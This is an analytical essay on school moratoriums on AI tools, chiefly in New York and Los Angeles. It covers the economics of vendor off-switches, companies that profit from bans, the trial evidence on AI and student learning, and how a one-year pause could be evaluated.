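Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells a reading program to schools with 1.6 million students. It charges $8 per student a year and makes $4 in profit. An off switch for the program's AI would cost $600,000 to build and $100,000 a year to maintain, or $900,000 over a three-year contract. Two customers ask for the switch as their contracts end.

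| | New York | Small district |
|---|---|---|
| Students using the program | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the company's sales | 25% | 0.125% |
| Profit over a three-year renewal | $4.8 million | $24,000 |
| Cost of the off switch | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Result of agreeing, compared with losing the customer | $3.9 million better off | $876,000 worse off |

The company should agree to New York's request and politely decline the small district's. The small district is just as serious, but its business is worth less than 3% of what the switch would cost.

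New York must also persuade the company that it would leave. If new books and training cost $30 per student, leaving would cost the city $12 million, and the company may doubt that officials would spend so much to avoid one feature. The company should still agree if it thinks the chance of losing New York is above about 19%, because 19% of $4.8 million is roughly $900,000. The mayor made the threat easier to believe by announcing that the city would drop any product whose AI a company could not switch off, since he would have to break his own rule to keep the program.

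A district's leverage also depends on when it asks for protections. If New York had paid for three years in advance and asked in the second month, the company would already have had the money and could have stalled for almost three years. A district that cannot wait for renewal needs a clause that lets it add protections during the contract. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet on the union agreement, says that districts can add its terms without renegotiating or renewing their contracts.

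Small districts can get the same result by acting together. The switch pays for itself at 75,000 students, so 38 districts of 2,000 students each would be enough. A state could organise such a group, and a union that negotiates one set of terms for every district does something similar. If other large cities joined New York, sellers would have more reason to offer an AI-free version. Axios reported in September that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

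Once the company has built the switch, it can offer it to the small district at almost no cost, so New York's demand may help schools that lacked the power to demand it themselves. But the company might provide the switch only to customers who ask, without telling the others about it.

Google is harder to sway for the same reason. New York's schools have 1.3 million Chromebooks. At a hypothetical $300 each, replacing them would cost $390 million, not counting teacher retraining, and Google knows this. Los Angeles at first only told students not to interact with Google's AI search summaries, but by late November it had disabled them on school devices, ABC News reported, so a search page without them is technically possible. Google more likely insists on keeping Search and its AI together for business reasons than for engineering ones.

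A district also has less leverage over a company whose product is free, because it has no payment to withhold. It can only threaten to deny the company the attention of the district's teachers and the chance to sell them something later.

### Have refusals changed any products?

Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigned for the moratorium, argues that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features. The example above supports her in principle, but the record so far is mixed. New York officials said that Amira, the AI reading tutor, would have its AI turned off. According to K-12 Dive, the campaigners' coalition understood that the city was ending its use of Amira altogether. Because Amira consists mostly of AI, turning the AI off may amount to ending its use.

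This change was for one customer and doesn't show that Amira's maker altered what it sells to other districts. The union agreement is stronger evidence of a change in the industry, since any district can ask for its terms, but it mostly changed what companies may do with data. A fair test of Clancy's claim would be whether sellers give every school an off switch by next autumn, including schools that never threatened to leave.

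### Companies that gain from a ban

Yondr benefits directly when schools restrict phones. A school of 1,000 students spends $20,000 to $25,000 on its pouches, and more later on replacements. Most states now require some restriction, but most of their laws don't require pouches, so Yondr gains most when a district believes that cheaper methods fail. That gives the company a reason to present the national study of its pouches as favourably as it did.

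An AI moratorium creates similar opportunities for other sellers. Los Angeles uses software to block AI tools, so any district that copies it is a possible customer for a filter company. Makers of AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, can sell to schools with or without a ban. A pause that covers school laptops but not homework may even increase demand for detectors, because teachers will want to know whether students wrote their own essays. Such an increase would be a reason for caution, since a false accusation of cheating can harm a student more than a weak essay would.

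Some AI companies can also profit from an AI ban. The five programs in New York's high school pilots, which Mamdani called "rigorously vetted", get up to 50,000 students and a recommendation from the country's largest school system, while their competitors wait. Seattle and Denver blocked ChatGPT and steered students to MagicSchool and Gemini. A seller may do better by seeking an exception to a ban than by fighting it, and officials who write exceptions can expect to hear from companies that want one.

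### Pressure or a change of mind

A company can benefit from the end of a ban without having arranged it. New York's schools department had been talking to technology companies before it ended its block on ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI gained from the decision. But the chancellor's stated reasons would explain it without any pressure from companies. Seattle already had Copilot at no extra cost, which is probably enough to explain why its mayor ended her pause on the tool in 2026.

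New York has also reversed itself against the sellers' interests. The education department consulted educational technology companies when it wrote its permissive guidance of March 2026. A month later the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, halted plans for an AI-focused high school after parents objected, as The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* reported. The chair of the panel due to vote on the school doubted that any member would have supported it, though he objected mainly to its selective admissions. The moratorium followed in September. These events show little sign that the companies had strong influence over the department.

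The evidence of seller influence is better in Virginia, where a former legislator and the new law's sponsor both described the companies' part in it. In Alameda, the evidence is an email. Comparable evidence for a school district would be its officials' calendars and early drafts of its AI policy, which a resident could request. A paragraph that appeared in a company's proposal before the district's policy would be stronger evidence than any inference from who profited.

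## What a one-year pause can and cannot measure

New York's officials have promised to assess their pause before deciding what to do next. Erin Mote, who runs the education group InnovateEDU, told K-12 Dive that the year was an opportunity to build evidence about AI tools. Researchers elsewhere have already run trials, which suggest what harms a pause might prevent and what benefits students might miss. But good trials are scarce. The essay *The 50 Percent Problem* cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, of which only 20 measured cause and effect.

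### Trials of AI and learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot that would give them the answers. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without a chatbot. Another group used a version that offered hints from teachers and withheld solutions, which almost eliminated the harm.

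Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that adults did worse on their own after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant. They paid people online to solve fraction problems, gave some of them an assistant, and removed it without warning before the last three problems. That group solved 57% of those problems, against 74% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with an assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment corrected this and found 71% against 77%, which is the better estimate. Part of the remaining gap may be due to annoyance, since wrong answers carried no penalty and participants could skip a problem with one click.

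*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later the gain was 0.21. It lasted for students who had asked the AI to explain things and faded for those who had let it write the essay. Each test had only a handful of questions, so the results are weak evidence on whether such gains would add up over a year.

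Students doing homework can stop once they have an answer, and that may matter more than which chatbot they use. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county for 30 months. It used difference-in-differences to compare students who took up AI at different times with students who never did. Six months after starting, AI users scored 18% higher on homework and spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%.

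That fall equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take a typical student to about the 8th percentile, which is hard to believe at first sight. According to the paper, averaging across subjects narrows the spread of scores and so makes the fall look larger. The effect is about half as large by the more usual measure, which is still huge. Students chose when to start using AI, so some may have started just as they were losing interest in school, and they reported the date from memory. However, the paper reports that users and non-users had nearly identical scores beforehand, and that drops this large almost never happened to students without AI. The direction of the result is probably right, but the size needs confirming elsewhere.

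Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. A smaller trial, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), fits this pattern. It gave 75 students in a proof-writing course early access to an AI helper and 78 students later access. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework but no better on a midterm taken without AI.

AI tutors that coach students look better, provided students use them:

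- In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Students whose tutoring messages came from an AI solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those with a human tutor. A human tutor checked each AI message before sending it, so this was not a test of an AI working alone.
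- *StudentBench* (2026) covered 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an exam for graduate school, and found equal gains from AI and human tutors. The researchers left out sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching browser tabs, which real schools can't do.
- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, spent two years testing Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers, in remedial maths lessons at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, or about three percentiles.

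The Tennessee gain matched what students get from the same practice software without the AI tutor, Khanmigo. The median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A district that paused AI but kept the practice software might therefore lose almost none of the gain.

A school pause mainly removes AI from lessons, which have a fixed length and a teacher in the room, and mostly leaves it in homework, which students do without a set time or a teacher present. It could easily remove the more useful uses of AI and leave the more harmful ones. However, none of these trials involved elementary school children, who make up much of the group that New York's pause covers.

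### How much AI use a school pause removes

A rough estimate needs three shares:

fall in total AI use = share on managed devices × share of that blocked × share of blocked use that does not move elsewhere

If 30% of students' AI use happens on managed devices, filters block 90% of that use, and half of the blocked use moves to other devices, students' total AI use falls by 13.5% (0.30 × 0.90 × 0.50).

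Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a national survey of 1,017 teenagers that spring, helps with the last share. Of those who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had met a block on a school device or network, and 59% of these had switched to a personal device. This doesn't show that the other 41% of blocked use stays off personal devices, because the survey counted a student who switched once the same as one who always does. It also counted classwork and homework together, so the 30% remains a guess.

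A phone restriction reduces the share of blocked use that moves elsewhere, but only during school hours. Suppose two-thirds of the use on managed devices happens at school, and that with phones locked away only 20% of it moves elsewhere when blocked, mostly to the evening. The other third happens on school laptops at home, where 59% still moves. The share that does not move is then (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 41%), or about 67%.

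| Case | On managed devices | Blocked | Not displaced | Fall in total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 30% | 90% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Displacement from the survey | 30% | 90% | 41% | 11.1% |
| Survey, with a phone rule that students obey | 30% | 90% | 67% | 18.1% |
| Perfect filter, no displacement | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The first column sets an upper limit on all the others. If only 10% of use happens on managed devices, a filter on those devices can't cut total use by more than 10%.

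A small fall in AI use would change scores only slightly. If removing all AI would raise average scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and the benefit is proportional to the use removed, a 13.5% fall in use would raise scores by 0.027 standard deviations, or about one percentile. That is roughly the same as the phone ban's effect in the Florida district, and it would be just as hard to detect.

### Why New York and Los Angeles are hard to evaluate

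Each pause started in every school at once, as the Florida district's phone ban did, so neither city has schools without a pause to compare against. The survey that New York has not published might make it possible to rank schools by earlier use, as the Florida researchers did.

The districts also cannot simply compare this year with last, because homework use was rising fast before the pauses. RAND found that the share of American students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, according to MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps*. If use kept rising at a similar rate, total use could go up even if a pause worked as intended.

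It is also unclear when the pause began for a given product in New York. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reported that the city released its list of affected products, which included the education department's own chatbot, only after more than a month of requests. Several companies said their products contained no prohibited AI, while others had switched features off and received permission to continue. A school may therefore have lost a feature in September or October, or never had it. Chancellor Samuels told Gould's radio station that schools might have more AI tools than the list covers.

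Both districts also cut screen time, so if elementary reading scores rise, nobody will be able to tell whether less AI or less screen time was the cause.

The high school pilots could have provided a cleaner test. But Gould reported that any high school can apply and officials choose among the applicants. The classes that get the tools will therefore probably have more enthusiastic teachers than the rest. The coalition that campaigned for a two-year pause complained to K-12 Dive that the pilots had no clear product evaluations. In its petition *Cancel the High School Pilots*, AIM for NYC argues that students "are not guinea pigs for big tech". Canceling the pilots would spare students a risk but also remove the part of New York's plan most likely to produce evidence.

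The spring's state test scores will also arrive too late for the review coalition, which reports in April 2027. Even those scores would cover only the first year, and phone pouches looked worst in their first year. In China, the full loss on entrance exams appeared about two years after students started using AI, and any recovery could be just as slow. By April the city can probably find out whether schools followed the rule and what teachers thought of it, but not whether students learned more.

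### Designs that would still work

New York's rule changes between grades 8 and 9, so the two grades can be compared. Suppose both take the same writing test, and eighth graders improve by 3 points in the pause year while ninth graders improve by 2. The pause's estimated effect would be one point, or zero if the same gap opened in a city without a pause. Schools that teach both grades would make the best sites, because the grades share a building and many of the staff. However, ninth graders can't use most chatbots at school either, so the comparison would mainly measure the effect of the pilots and AI lessons.

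Comparing whole districts gives a larger contrast. Researchers could compare New York and Los Angeles with other big districts whose scores on a shared test had followed a similar path. Hamilton County in Tennessee, for example, gives its students a nationally scaled maths test three times a year. Some comparison districts will have their own AI rules, since 23% of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey said their school banned AI. With only two pausing districts, the usual measures of uncertainty aren't very reliable. Researchers could instead repeat the calculation for, say, 40 districts that changed nothing, treating each as if it had paused. If 15 of them show a bigger "effect" than New York's, the New York result could easily be due to chance.

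A lottery for pilot places would give even stronger evidence. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which grades in each school got the tutor, so students with and without it shared the same principal and building. New York could let every qualified class apply, then randomly choose which start in the first term and which in the second, as the proof-writing course did. This would expose no more students to AI than the pilots already do, which partly answers the petition.

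The lottery would have to be large. Suppose 50,000 students took part and another 50,000 waited, in classes of 30, and differences between classes accounted for a fifth of the variation in scores. The city could then reliably detect an average effect as small as about 0.05 standard deviations. If it split the students five ways to judge each tool separately, it could detect only effects of about 0.1 or more, and would probably miss a gain like Tennessee's.

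Filter logs are the cheapest source of data, and can record the time and school of each attempt to open a blocked tool. If the districts kept logs from last spring, they could rank schools by earlier AI use and copy the Florida method. Evening traffic from school laptops would also help replace the guessed 30%. But a fall in attempts could mean that students gave up or that they switched to their phones, so the districts would need an anonymous student survey too. Logs also reveal changes that surveys miss. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) notes that surveys show little change in how students learn, yet concludes that generative AI has cut both the time students spend studying maths problems and what they gain from them.

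Schools already have another useful measure, the gap between homework marks and marks on tests taken in class. In China, homework marks rose as test marks fell. If a pause reduces copying, the gap should narrow, and teachers could check that within months instead of waiting for state tests.

For the younger grades, the best chance to measure effects comes when the pause ends. New York could choose half of its middle schools by lottery to get a guided tutor back in September 2027, and the other half could get it back half a year later. This would provide the comparison group that the pause's sudden start ruled out, and the city still has time to plan it.

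### When waiting is worth it

Economists see value in waiting when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on the way. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a district is considering whether to use an AI tutor for five years. The tutor is equally likely to provide 10 units of benefit a year or to do 8 units of harm a year.

| Choice | If the tutor helps | If it harms | Average |
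|---|---|---|---|
| Commit for five years now | +50 | −40 | +5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then commit | +40 | −32 | +4 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, then decide | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| Try it for a year, learn the answer, leave free of charge | +50 | −8 | +21 |
| Try it for a year, learn the answer, pay 10 to leave | +50 | −18 | +16 |

Waiting a year is far better than committing without information, but only if the district learns something in that time. Otherwise, it faces the same gamble a year later. A trial year is slightly better than waiting if the district loses nothing by leaving, and worse if it loses more than 2 units.

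Leaving a product can be hard because some contracts run for years and teachers rebuild lessons around it. Lost skills may be the hardest to reverse, particularly for a child learning to read. But the Tennessee trial suggests that students lose little by going a year without a guided tutor.

The main argument against waiting is that some students have no good alternative. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of their program at about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. If AI tutors can match human ones for students who engage with them, a pause does the most harm to families who can't pay for a tutor. Another objection is that institutions learn to use a technology only by using it. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, compared generative AI with electric power, which brought factories their largest gains only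 after firms reorganised production around it. This argument suits offices better than schools. Italian programmers produced about 6% less during the country's ChatGPT block, and that lost output matters to an employer, but a school wants students to be able to do the work themselves.

Evidence also goes out of date. Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss from five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. Khan Academy changed Khanmigo during the Tennessee trial so that it opened by default, and redesigned it again afterwards. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) addresses this with small randomised trials that teachers run themselves and can repeat as the software changes. Findings about how people use AI may last longer than findings about a product. Asking for answers harmed learning with several different chatbots, and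 opening Khanmigo by default made no detectable difference to how often students used it.

A district that pauses also relies on evidence from districts that don't. The Tennessee results exist because Hamilton County let some grades use the tutor. If every district had paused in 2024, none would have produced this kind of evidence.

Waiting is therefore the better choice for young children if the district would otherwise sign a long contract or rebuild its teaching, and if somebody is running a trial that will finish before the decision. Harm to young children may be hard to repair. Trying a tool is better for older students who will soon leave school, if the tool coaches them, the contract is short and a lottery decides who gets it. New York's split between the lower grades and high school roughly fits this reasoning, though its pilots don't use a lottery.

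Temporary rules also often end or become indefinite for reasons unrelated to evidence. New York dropped its first ChatGPT block within months without measuring its effect, while Amazon's one-year pause on police face searches became indefinite. The city could guard against both outcomes by announcing this winter what it will do if the April report is inconclusive. It might, for example, let the pause expire by lottery in grades 6 to 8 and extend it for a year in lower grades.
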